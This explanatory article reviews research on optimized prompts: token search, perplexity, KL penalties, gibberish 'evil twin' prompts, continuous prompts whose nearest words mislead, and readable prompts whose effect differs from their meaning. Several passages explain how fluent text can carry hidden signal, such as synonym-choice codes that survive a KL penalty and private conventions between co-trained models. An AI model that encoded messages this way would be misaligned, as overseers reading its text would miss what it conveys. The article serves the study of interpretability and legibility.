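# When optimized text stays readable but stops meaning what it says

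## Readable text, optimization and hidden signal: the basic ideas

Optimized text is text that an automatic procedure has chosen for its measured effect on a machine, usually a language model. A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Researchers look for instructions that raise a model's accuracy, inputs that make it misbehave, and descriptions of the numbers inside it. They also train models to write out reasoning that leads to correct answers more often. They often require ordinary words, hoping that a person can then read the result and tell what it will do. Sometimes a person can, but in other cases the text reads as plain English while its effect comes from a detail of wording that a person would overlook.

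The target model is the model whose behaviour an optimized text should produce or describe. The function of a text is its effect on the machine that reads it, measured by changes in that machine's output or internal state. A text is legible if a human reader can predict its function from its ordinary meaning, so a text can be easy to read without being legible. Hidden signal is information that changes what the machine does but that nobody can recover from the text's ordinary meaning.

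### Tokens and vocabularies

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text drawn from a fixed, numbered list called the vocabulary. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building this list. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. In the toy text "set new new renew reset renew", the first merge joins "n" and "e", the second adds "w", and after four merges the vocabulary includes "re" as a piece that begins words.

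Real vocabularies come from tens of thousands of merges and contain about 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The vocabulary of OpenAI's *gpt-oss* models has 201,088. Most common English words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces. Vocabularies also include word fragments, foreign words and symbols, so an unrestricted search over them won't necessarily stay within English. Details that hardly matter to a person can also change how text is split. In the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" is one token in the middle of a sentence but two when it opens a sentence with a capital letter.

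### What it means to optimize a text

An optimization problem over text has a score, a set of allowed strings, and a way of searching that set. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, write the first two parts in one line:

maximize R(y(z, x)) over all strings z in V^T

Here z is the prompt (the text that goes into the model ahead of or around the task), x is the input, y(z, x) is the model's output, and R turns that output into a number, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. V^T is the set of all strings of T tokens from the vocabulary V. With OpenAI's 201,088-token vocabulary, there are about 3.3 × 10^26 strings of only five tokens. Nobody can try them all, so a search is needed. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes prompt optimization as a search space plus a search strategy. The result is the best prompt seen before the search stops,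 and a better one may exist.

Limits on the allowed strings can be hard or soft. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) tried one of each in *Prompts have evil twins*, and neither takes a prompt's meaning into account. The hard limit removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the Llama models' vocabulary because they did not appear in a sample of English text. The soft limit was a fluency penalty, a term that worsens the score of improbable prompts. With a soft limit, the search will still choose an improbable prompt if it improves the rest of the score by more than the penalty.

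One way to search is to swap tokens under gradient guidance. A gradient gives the direction in which to nudge a set of numbers so that a score rises fastest. Tokens come only in whole units, so nobody can nudge "cat" slightly towards a better word, but inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, its embedding, and a gradient does exist for those. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used it to draw up a shortlist. For one position in the prompt, they estimated the benefit of inserting each vocabulary token w as

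estimated gain from w = w · ∇ log p(correct label | prompt)

where w stands for the token's embedding, the dot for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up, and ∇ for the gradient at that position. The estimate is cheap because one pass forward and one pass back through the model serve for the whole vocabulary. It is also rough, since it treats the score as a straight line. So they took the top k candidates (10 or 100 in their work on film reviews), ran the model on each, kept the best and moved on. The best prompt for one model on that task consisted of five tokens, mostly real words, in no grammatical order.

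Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, changes the model that writes the text instead of editing the text directly. Deng and colleagues attached a small trainable network to a fixed language model and used the combination to generate prompts one token at a time. The target model then read each finished prompt together with an input, a reward function scored the output, and training made well-rewarded choices more likely. This method doesn't need the target model's gradients, so it also works on models offered only as an online service. The rewards are noisy, partly because some inputs are easier than others, so Deng and colleagues compared each prompt with other prompts on the same input to correct for that. A model rewarded only for the probability of the right label might also find prompts that push every input towards one label, so they designed a reward that favours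 getting each example right.

A more recent approach has a language model propose candidates and keeps the ones that score well. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a small batch of tasks. A language model then revises the prompt using a record of the run, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages. If the revision does better on the same batch, it joins a pool, and later revisions start from prompts in the pool that hold the best score on at least one example. One prompt grew from a single line into a page of advice, with headings, on how to write a follow-up search query. Over six tasks, the method beat a standard form of reinforcement learning on the model's weights by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. The candidates are fluent from the start because a language model writes them, often in response to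 a stated failure. This makes readable results more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because selection still depends on score, and a quirk in the target model can determine which of two equally sensible wordings scores higher.

### Perplexity

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define it as the inverse of the probability that a model gives a text, adjusted for length by taking the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens. An equivalent form uses logarithms:

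perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it) )

Suppose a model reads "The kettle is boiling" and assigns these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given what came before | −ln of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| kettle | 0.002 | 6.215 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| boiling | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The last column adds up to 10.597. Dividing by four gives 2.649, so the perplexity is exp(2.649), or about 14.1. If the same four words are scrambled to "Boiling the is kettle" and their probabilities are 0.0001, 0.05, 0.0004 and 0.00005, the perplexity rises to nearly 1,800.

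A perplexity of 14 means the model was, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three colour words. If all three are equally likely, any text has perplexity 3. If "red" has probability 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has perplexity 1.89, although three words are still possible at every step.

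Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. Jurafsky and Martin scored one set of *Wall Street Journal* articles with three simple models and got 962 from a model that ignored context, 170 from one that used the previous word, and 109 from one that used the previous two. They add that perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies. Whether a filter rejects a text for high perplexity therefore depends on which model does the scoring. Even a low perplexity shows only that the text was predictable to that model, which is a poor proxy for whether a person can read it and see what it does.

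### KL divergence

Perplexity concerns one text. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. In words, it is the average amount by which the log-probability under the first distribution exceeds the log-probability under the second, when the outcomes come from the first:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × [log P(x) − log Q(x)]

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads three times in four, then KL(P‖Q) with natural logarithms is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25), or about 0.144. Swapping the coins gives about 0.131, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

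Researchers use the measure in two ways when they study optimized text. The first is to compare how two prompts affect a model's output. Melamed and colleagues sampled outputs that a model gave to an original prompt. For each output, they took its log-probability given the original prompt, subtracted its log-probability given a candidate prompt, and averaged the differences. A small average means that the two prompts have nearly the same effect on the model, even if they look different. Searching for a candidate with a low average amounts to searching for the prompt that makes the sampled outputs most probable.

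The second use is to hold a writer in place during reinforcement learning. A KL penalty charges a model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for the chemistry of catalysts, computes the charge token by token:

charge = (1/T) × Σ [log π(token t) − log π_ref(token t)]

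Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference, each probability takes the earlier tokens into account, and T is the length of the output. A coefficient β sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. The penalty's stated purpose is to stop the model from losing its command of language and format, or from exploiting the reward. Some training recipes leave it out. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets β to zero, citing other work in which removing the penalty improved performance. That recipe still limits how far each update can move the model, but it doesn't pull the model back towards its starting point.

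### Real words, fluent sentences and meaning

People who ask for "readable" output may mean that the text should consist of real words, that it should be fluent, or that it should have its effect through its meaning. A vocabulary limit can ensure, or nearly ensure, that the words are real. Perplexity and KL penalties encourage fluency, but no standard term in the score ensures that the text has its effect through its meaning.

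Text can consist entirely of dictionary words without being fluent, as in "Window seven borrowed the quietly of marble." It can also be fluent but lack the third property, a meaning that explains its effect. Suppose that placing the sentence "Our office moved to the second floor in March" before a film review makes a certain model label the review positive, whatever the review says. The sentence is grammatical, probable and easy to understand, but understanding it doesn't help a person predict the effect. "Label every review positive" could have the same effect on the same model, and its meaning would explain why.

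A text can work through its meaning and still lack the other two properties, so the three are not successive levels. "Sort revews pls, postive or negtive" has misspelled words and would score badly on perplexity, but any reader can tell what it is for. Mixed cases are probably common. An instruction may get most of its effect from its meaning and a little more from the choice of a particular verb, for reasons nobody can explain.

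### How much room readable wording leaves

Suppose a paragraph has ten places where either of two synonyms would work equally well, such as "big" or "large". The paragraph then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, all fluent and all with the same meaning. A writer and a reader who share a codebook can use the choice of version to send any one of 1,024 messages. That choice carries 10 bits of information, one for each place, which someone reading only for meaning would miss.

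Perplexity allows a broader estimate of how much choice a text contains. Text at perplexity 16 has the equivalent of 16 equally likely options at each token, which is about 4 bits of choice per token (2^4 = 16). A 100-token passage therefore has around 400 bits. Lowering perplexity reduces this number slowly, and text at perplexity 4 still has 2 bits per token.

These figures are upper limits. Much of the 4 bits comes from choosing what to say, and a writer that must deliver a particular visible message can choose only the wording. Steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text, also requires a reader that can decode them. If a model responds to "big" and "large" in the same way, the choice between them conveys nothing to that model.

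However, even a small hidden signal can matter, because a single bit is enough to switch a decision from "reject" to "approve". An optimizer also doesn't have to plan a code. It can try many of the 1,024 versions and keep whichever scores highest, while meeting a requirement for fluent English at every step.

A KL penalty does penalize such a code. If the reference model would pick each of two synonyms half the time, and the trained writer always picks the one the code requires, each place adds ln 1 − ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the sum. Ten places add 6.9. In a text of 200 tokens, this raises the per-token average in the formula from *CatalyticMLLM* by only 0.035, before β scales it. Whether the code persists through training depends on how much reward it adds.

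### Frozen and co-trained readers

How a model could become able to read a code depends on whether the model changes during optimization. In all the searches above, the target model is a frozen reader, meaning that it stays fixed while the text or the writer changes. Shin and colleagues changed only the prompt, Deng and colleagues changed only the small network in the writer, and Agrawal and colleagues also left the model's weights unchanged. A frozen reader's earlier training determines how it responds to wording. Some of those responses may be odd, and a search can find and use them, but it cannot add new ones.

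A co-trained reader is trained along with the writer. The main current example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An activation is a list of numbers that a model computes partway through processing a text. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in writing, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training improves the two together, and according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, their score is how closely the rebuilt activation resembles the original. Anthropic found that the descriptions became more informative as the score rose. But *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that the training objective does not require the descriptions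 to be legible, let alone accurate.

When two models are trained together, an accidental correlation can grow into a private convention. Suppose that early in training the verbalizer writes "large" slightly more often than "big" when some number in the activation is high. The reconstructor learns this correlation and starts to rebuild a higher number whenever "large" appears. "Large" then earns a better score when the number is high, so training makes the verbalizer use it more often in those cases, and the correlation gets stronger. After enough rounds, the choice between the two synonyms encodes a number that isn't part of either word's meaning. A person reading the description sees an ordinary adjective, and so does a language model that took no part in the training.

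## Prompts found by searching the vocabulary token by token

A token-by-token search for prompts to a frozen reader favors sensible text only if it raises the score. Early searches produced prompts that made very little sense. Deng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with 16 labelled examples per class, to find prompts of two or five tokens for RoBERTa-large, a fill-in-the-blank language model from 2019. The five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy over seven classification tasks, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts and 69.5% for fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own weights on the same examples.

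The winning prompts were mostly gibberish. One that Deng and colleagues trained to change the sentiment of a review was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". They also restricted the search to more fluent choices, which cut the prompts' average perplexity from about 254,000 to 82. One of the fluent prompts for making reviews positive was "I love my life (". The fluent prompts did much worse, mainly because the rewritten reviews kept less of the original content (52.4 against 72.1 on an automatic measure).

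### Evil twins

Melamed and colleagues tested whether a gibberish prompt can do the same job as an ordinary instruction, which a task score doesn't show. They took a natural prompt and searched for a different string with the same effect, which they called its evil twin. For each of 100 instructions, they drew 100 responses from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and searched for the prompt that made those responses most probable, and so had the lowest estimated KL divergence from the original. The search uses only the responses, not the wording of the original.

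Melamed and colleagues searched with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method other researchers had developed to attack chat models. It works like AutoPrompt, except that it shortlists replacement tokens for every position in the prompt before testing a batch of single-token swaps. They ran it both from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) and from GPT-4's one-sentence guess at what prompt could have produced the same 100 responses (a warm start). That guess also served as the baseline.

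| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | KL of guess | Readable fragments in the twin | KL of twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | "Produ", "stars", "efect" | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | "aerate soil", "két" (Hungarian for "two"), "ways" | 3.7 |
| Identify the associations to the following word: eternity. | Can you enumerate some significant associations or ideas related to 'eternity'? | 12.9 | "associations", "eternity" | 3.9 |

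Warm-started twins came closer to the original's effect than GPT-4's guess did on 92 of the 100 prompts. Cold-started twins did so on only 54, so the best twins came from searches that started with English sentences. Some of the advantage came from details that GPT-4 dropped. Its question about soil left out the number two, which the twin includes in Hungarian. GPT-4 also guessed only once, without measuring the KL divergence, while the search tested many candidates. Garbled prompts can copy an instruction closely, but a better English paraphrase might have done so too.

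Two changes meant to make the twins more intelligible removed some of the strange tokens, but neither brought the twins closer to the original's function. Adding a fluency penalty produced a closer prompt than the ordinary warm-started search on only 30% of the instructions, though the penalized prompts still beat GPT-4's guess 81% of the time. Limiting the vocabulary to tokens from English text made no statistically significant difference.

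### Shuffling and replacing tokens

Melamed and colleagues tested whether token order matters less in a twin than in a natural prompt, as it would if the twin were just a bag of keywords. They shuffled the tokens in each natural prompt and its twin, then measured how much the output changed. The table gives the share of pairs in which shuffling changed the output more for the natural prompt.

| Target model | Start of the search | Natural prompt more sensitive to order |
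|---|---|---|
| Pythia, seven sizes | arbitrary tokens | 100% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-4's guess | 97% |
| Gemma-2B | GPT-4's guess | 84% |
| Gemma-2B | arbitrary tokens | 63% |
| Vicuna-7B | arbitrary tokens | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4's guess | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4's guess | 25% |

The bag-of-keywords account fits Pythia and Phi-2 well but fails for Mistral. The starting point also seems to matter, at least for Gemma, and every Pythia search used a cold start. Part of the difference between model families could therefore come from how the searches were started.

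Next they replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with a placeholder for unknown text. A replacement generally changed the output more in a twin than in a natural prompt, most clearly in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2. Very few tokens in those twins could be replaced without changing the output. They had expected a few keywords to account for the effect and the junk around them to be dispensable.

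A single placeholder is a crude test, however. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tried many substitutes for each token and got more mixed results. Their prompts had ten tokens and had to make Pythia-6.9B produce one exact continuation. They first deleted every token they could without changing that continuation, and 73% of the 208 prompts could lose at least one. Then they tried each of 10,000 common tokens in every remaining position. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged, and half had 15 or fewer. When a token had few substitutes, they tended to be related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Other tokens were fillers, which could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens but not deleted. That could explain the placeholder result, since a filler position may need some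 ordinary token but work about equally well with many of them.

A few substitutions changed the output in ways a person could have predicted. In one garbled prompt, swapping "Phoenix" for "Toronto" turned a continuation about the largest city in Arizona into one about the largest city in Canada. This tendency was weak overall. When a swap changed exactly one word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

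A twin's last token mattered most, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. Shuffling the tokens before it also changed the continuation greatly, which Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues had not expected. On a scale where 1 means an identical continuation, shuffling every token gave 0.03 and shuffling all but the last gave 0.06. Natural prompts pruned in the same way did no better when shuffled. On average, pruning could remove 61% of a natural prompt's tokens without changing the continuation. At least some of the oddity of twins therefore comes from how these models process any text.

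### What transfer shows

Twins that Melamed and colleagues found on Vicuna also worked on models that played no part in the search, which a quirk in one model's weights can't easily explain. GPT-4 graded whether each response answered the original prompt, and gave its top grade to 75 of 100 responses from Google's Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 from Vicuna-7B.

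Shared meaning could explain it. Together, "aerate soil", "ways" and a foreign word for "two" give any capable model most of the information needed to answer the original prompt, and a search that starts from GPT-4's English is likely to keep phrases such as "aerate soil". Another possible explanation is that models trained on overlapping text share quirks. The grading can't separate these explanations. It is also much coarser than KL divergence, since a response can answer the original prompt without resembling the target model's usual answer.

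The gibberish prompts from Deng and colleagues also transferred between seven models of the RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. Accuracy on two-way sentiment classification ranged from 59% to 91% depending on the pair of models, so some transferred prompts did barely better than guessing. Prompts transferred well from small models to large ones but lost accuracy in the other direction. Melamed and colleagues found the reverse among Pythia models. They measured KL divergence rather than task accuracy, so the two results may not conflict, but they don't support a general rule about model size.

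*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) found that AutoPrompt's prompts performed worse on other models. Searching with several models produced prompts that generalized well. These prompts contained more existing English words, depended less on word order and spread their information more evenly over their tokens, as one would expect if meaning were what the models had in common. Readable wording alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a prompt transfer. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) found that fluent prompts unrelated to the task had effects specific to the model and the benchmark.

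### Which tokens, and what happens inside the model

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of about 46,000 whole words, so that its twins couldn't contain word fragments. The twins were still nonsense. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a string that starts "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends "waved glanced dancers."

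They scored each token by how much deleting it changed the output, measured in KL divergence. In that twin, the final full stop scored 16.2 and the next highest token, "Bee", only 2.8. In the original sentence, the full stop scored 14.8 and "Tom" 7.7. One token dominated in most prompts, natural or optimized, across this model and 17 open models of up to three billion parameters. Most of the influential tokens were punctuation or nouns. The clearest difference between natural and optimized prompts, checked in two models with known training data, was that the twins used tokens less common in that data. Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that models have learned less about rare tokens, which may therefore give the search a stronger signal. If so, some of the strange vocabulary comes from the search method and carries no message.

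Twins and natural prompts also differ inside the model. At each layer (one of the model's successive stages of computation), Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained a simple classifier on a few of the numbers the model computes at the prompt's last token. The classifier told twins from natural prompts with high accuracy but was near chance at telling natural prompts from random ones, so it wasn't simply detecting disorder.

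A difference that a classifier can find may not affect the output. To test this, the researchers zeroed the numbers that best distinguished twins from natural prompts, expecting this to disrupt the output more for twins. In most layers, it disrupted both about equally. They also converted each layer's state into a prediction of the next token. In chat-tuned models, a prompt and its twin gave similar predictions in the early layers, drifted apart in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. The late convergence is expected, because the researchers had kept only twins with similar outputs. The gap in the middle means that the model can reach nearly the same output through different intermediate states.

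Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, studied two small models and suggested that only natural prompts use a genuinely linguistic circuit. They used five-token AutoPrompt prompts to retrieve facts, such as the continent a place belongs to. In the larger model, these prompts reached 46.1% accuracy, against 28.8% for human prompts, and had a perplexity of about 30,000, against 400. On a scale from 0 to 100, the sets of internal units that machine-made and human prompts activated overlapped by only 13 to 26, while those for prompts of the same type overlapped by 33 to 66. However, one of the machine-made prompts for the continent task contains the word "Antarctica", so a prompt can evidently activate unusual units and still include a word related to the task.

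### Garbled text that models can read

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case that strings that look like noise can carry meaning. They used a search similar to GCG to turn each of a set of ordinary sentences into such a string. The search scored candidates by how likely two models were to produce the original sentence when told to translate the string into natural language.

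They first used the strings as background for plainly worded questions. One set was about invented companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Five models that weren't used in the search averaged 98% with the original text, 80% with the garbled version, and 54% with the same words shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks. On 100 simple arithmetic problems, which require knowing which number belongs to what, they averaged 88% with the original, 54% with the garbled version, and 27% with the shuffled words.

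The fine-tuning experiment used LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. GPT-4 first shortened the instructions, because the search couldn't handle long ones. Duan and colleagues then trained three models on garbled instructions with the answers left in normal English, and compared them with models trained on the shortened originals. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better responses on a standard set of instructions. The models trained on garbled text had win rates of 49.78%, 47.13% and 52.22%, which average 49.71%, where 50% means a tie. (Elsewhere the paper puts the average at 48.82%, which is also close to a tie.)

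Near-parity sounds remarkable, but the answers alone teach a model a lot. A second benchmark, which draws on many question-answering tests, shows how much:

| Base model | Original instructions | Garbled instructions | No instructions | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

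For the two smaller models, leaving out the instructions lowered performance by only 0.041 and 0.023, so garbled instructions had little to recover. The largest model is a better test because its performance fell by 0.129 without instructions. Garbled instructions restored about nine tenths of that loss. Random tokens restored none of it, so the model must have got something useful from the garbled text.

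Duan and colleagues argue that models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the words that remain. When they deleted tokens one by one, deleting tokens from the original sentence tended to change the model's final state more than deleting added ones. As the model processed the question, its internal state for a garbled passage also moved towards its state for the natural version, especially at words related to the passage, so the question apparently helps the model interpret the passage.

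Duan and colleagues showed that models can repair scrambled English, but not that all effective gibberish is scrambled English. Every search started from the shuffled words of the original sentence, and the score rewarded strings that models could translate back. When they removed the original words from both the starting point and the candidates, the results were much worse.

### Repaired meaning or unrelated effect

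The evidence for repair is strongest where the prompt has to supply a topic. When an instruction asks for text about soil, for example, the model has no other source for that topic, and the twins of such instructions contain recognizable pieces of them. People can also identify some of the tokens that matter. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues labelled tokens as important or not after seeing both prompt and continuation. Those they marked important had a median of 2 workable substitutes, against 15 for the rest. Gibberish can also come from deleting parts of meaningful text. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that pruning clear demonstrations until they seem incoherent can match or beat the best automatic prompt optimizers on several tasks.

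The other reading, that the effect has nothing to do with meaning, is best supported in tasks where the prompt has less to supply. In *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023), prompts made of tokens sampled at random from the vocabulary improved on a human baseline by 10%. Sampling text relevant to the task added less than another 1%. In a classification task, the input already provides the content, and a prompt may only need to tip the model towards one kind of answer. Many strings could do that by accident, and a search will keep whichever does it best. This reading probably fits the short classification prompts from Deng and colleagues better than it fits evil twins of full instructions. But even in the twins, meaning doesn't obviously explain the rare tokens or the sensitivity to fillers.

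Neither reading explains why searches arrive at gibberish so reliably when good English prompts exist. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace this to a term missing from the score. The usual search looks for a question q that makes an answer a probable and ignores how probable q itself is. They minimize both parts:

−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

The second term is a fluency penalty, known in Bayesian statistics as a prior, here over questions. Without it, a fluent question has no advantage over any other string, and the vocabulary allows far more nonsensical strings than sentences.

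Even with the term added, GCG still produced mostly gibberish from a random start, though starting from a fluent question helped a great deal. Nando Tezoh and colleagues did best with a sampling method that starts from a fluent question, proposes small edits, and accepts or rejects each according to the combined probability. On 371 question-and-answer pairs, with a one-billion-parameter model, it produced more fluent prompts than any other method. The model was slightly less confident of the answer with these prompts than with the real questions, whereas plain GCG's prompts made it more confident.

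The sampled prompts are readable, but a reader can't always predict the model's answer from them. For a question about who won the 2018 French Grand Prix, the sampler returned "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century", and the model answered Sebastian Vettel. Another method produced almost the same question, ending "in the world?", and the model answered Denny Hulme, a champion from the 1960s.

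## Readable prompts that do not describe what they make a model do

A prompt can be a block of trained numbers instead of tokens. To read such a block, researchers usually translate it into the nearest words. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found in *Prompt Waywardness* that this translation can be readable yet have nothing to do with the prompt's effect.

### Continuous prompts and their nearest words

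When a person types a prompt, the model looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, and computes with those vectors. A continuous prompt supplies the vectors directly, one for each position. Training adjusts them freely while the model's weights stay fixed, and the resulting vectors rarely match the embedding of any real token.

Researchers put a continuous prompt into words by projecting each of its vectors to the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with that vector. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "film" at (1, 0) and "sheep" at (0, 1). The vector (0.2, 0.9) has a dot product of 0.2 with "film" and 0.9 with "sheep", so it projects to "sheep". The vector (0.4, 0.7) also projects to "sheep", although the model receives different numbers in the two cases.

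The waywardness hypothesis is that a good continuous prompt for any task can project to any text. Formally, for every length L, model M and dataset D there is a small Δ such that, for any text p of L tokens, there exists a continuous prompt c with

|loss(c) − loss(c*)| < Δ and proj(c) = p

Here c* is the best continuous prompt of the same length with no constraint on its projection, and both losses come from held-out test data. The text p may be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it. The hypothesis doesn't fix the size of Δ, so Khashabi and colleagues estimated the gap by experiment. They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, to minimize

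task loss + γ × (squared distance between c and the embeddings of p) / L

with γ set to 0.01. Of their 62 target texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection.

| Task | Accuracy without a target text (%) | Accuracy with an irrelevant target text (%) | Word overlap with the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
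| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Types of question | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One prompt that sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy projected, word for word, to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt, which rated films, projected to a line of computer code. Using accurate task descriptions as targets reduced accuracy by 1.6% on average, about as much as using irrelevant text. When a projection didn't fully match its target, the wrong word was sometimes related to the task. In one film-rating prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%.

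Part of the explanation is that each token has a whole region of vectors that project to it, so a text fixes only which region each vector lies in. The other part is depth, because a continuous prompt enters below the first layer and every later layer can build on a small difference in its numbers. The accuracy loss shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which fits this account. But larger GPT-2 models also have longer embeddings, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The argument about regions applies to any model that uses embeddings, but the gaps were measured only in GPT-2.

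In these experiments, people attach the words to the vectors afterwards as labels, and the model never reads them. Typing the same words would give the model a different input, because it would receive the words' exact embeddings without the trained offsets. The experiments therefore don't test whether models understand English instructions, but they do show that the nearest words can't be relied on to describe a continuous prompt. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a company that screens job applicants with a continuous prompt biased against a minority, and reassures its customers by showing them a harmless projection.

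### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Prompts made of real words can also fail to describe their effect. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to go around the two sentences. Good templates contained a question such as "Are we justified in saying that...?" Misleading ones contained a question about a different task, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant ones inserted an unrelated remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes, and null templates added no words.

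Models trained on a few labelled examples learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with good ones. This held for every model tested, from 235 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion (GPT-3 saw the examples in its prompt instead of training on them). Misleading templates gave less consistent results. T0, a three-billion-parameter model, learned as well from mildly misleading templates as from good ones, but learned more slowly from wildly misleading ones.

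The labelled examples could explain much of this, since they already define the task. But T0++, a larger relative of T0 trained on many written instructions, did something similar without examples. It reached 78% accuracy when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. Two sentences with a question between them may be enough to suggest the task.

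Null templates did far worse than the rest, so the templates did affect the models' performance. The choice of answer words also had a large effect. When Webson and Pavlick swapped "yes" and "no", so that "no" meant that the second sentence followed, one small model's median accuracy after 32 examples fell by 22.2 points. Models often did better with an irrelevant question answered with "yes" or "no" than with a good instruction answered with "cat" or "dog".

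Webson and Pavlick concluded that models don't use instructions as people do. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) points out that this conclusion assumes people would do much better with good instructions than with irrelevant or misleading ones.

Recent models can follow instructions much more closely. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave five coding models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and GLM-5, correct or incorrect diagnoses of what was wrong with a program. The models did worst with incorrect diagnoses, worse than when they reasoned through the problem without a diagnosis. Yet when the same models were asked to judge the incorrect diagnoses, they overwhelmingly identified them as wrong. The misleading instructions therefore had the effect their meaning would predict. Repairing code is very different from answering yes or no, so the contrast with 2021 may be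 due as much to the task as to progress in the models.

Even so, instruction-tuned models react to details that don't affect meaning. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), removing the instruction from multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by up to about 11%, while relabelling the options with Roman numerals lowered it by about 30%.

### Eccentric prompts

The best-known odd prompt comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024). Battle and Gollapudi first tested 60 hand-written combinations of phrases such as "This will be fun!" on grade-school arithmetic problems with three open models, then had each model optimize its own prompt. The best prompt Llama2-70B produced using 50 questions included a request to "plot a course through this turbulence" and the start of an answer written as a captain's log with a stardate. They concluded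 that an affinity for *Star Trek* could improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

The reported scores give little support for this, because each prompt did best on the questions used to select it. The *Star Trek* prompt scored 66% on the questions used to find it but 52% on 50 new ones, where the model scored 60% with no system message. The best hand-written prompt was chosen from 60 for its score on those new questions, and it got 68% on them but 44% on the first set. The 8-point gap between the *Star Trek* prompt and no system message is only four answers out of 50, so the data don't show that the starship framing hurt, either.

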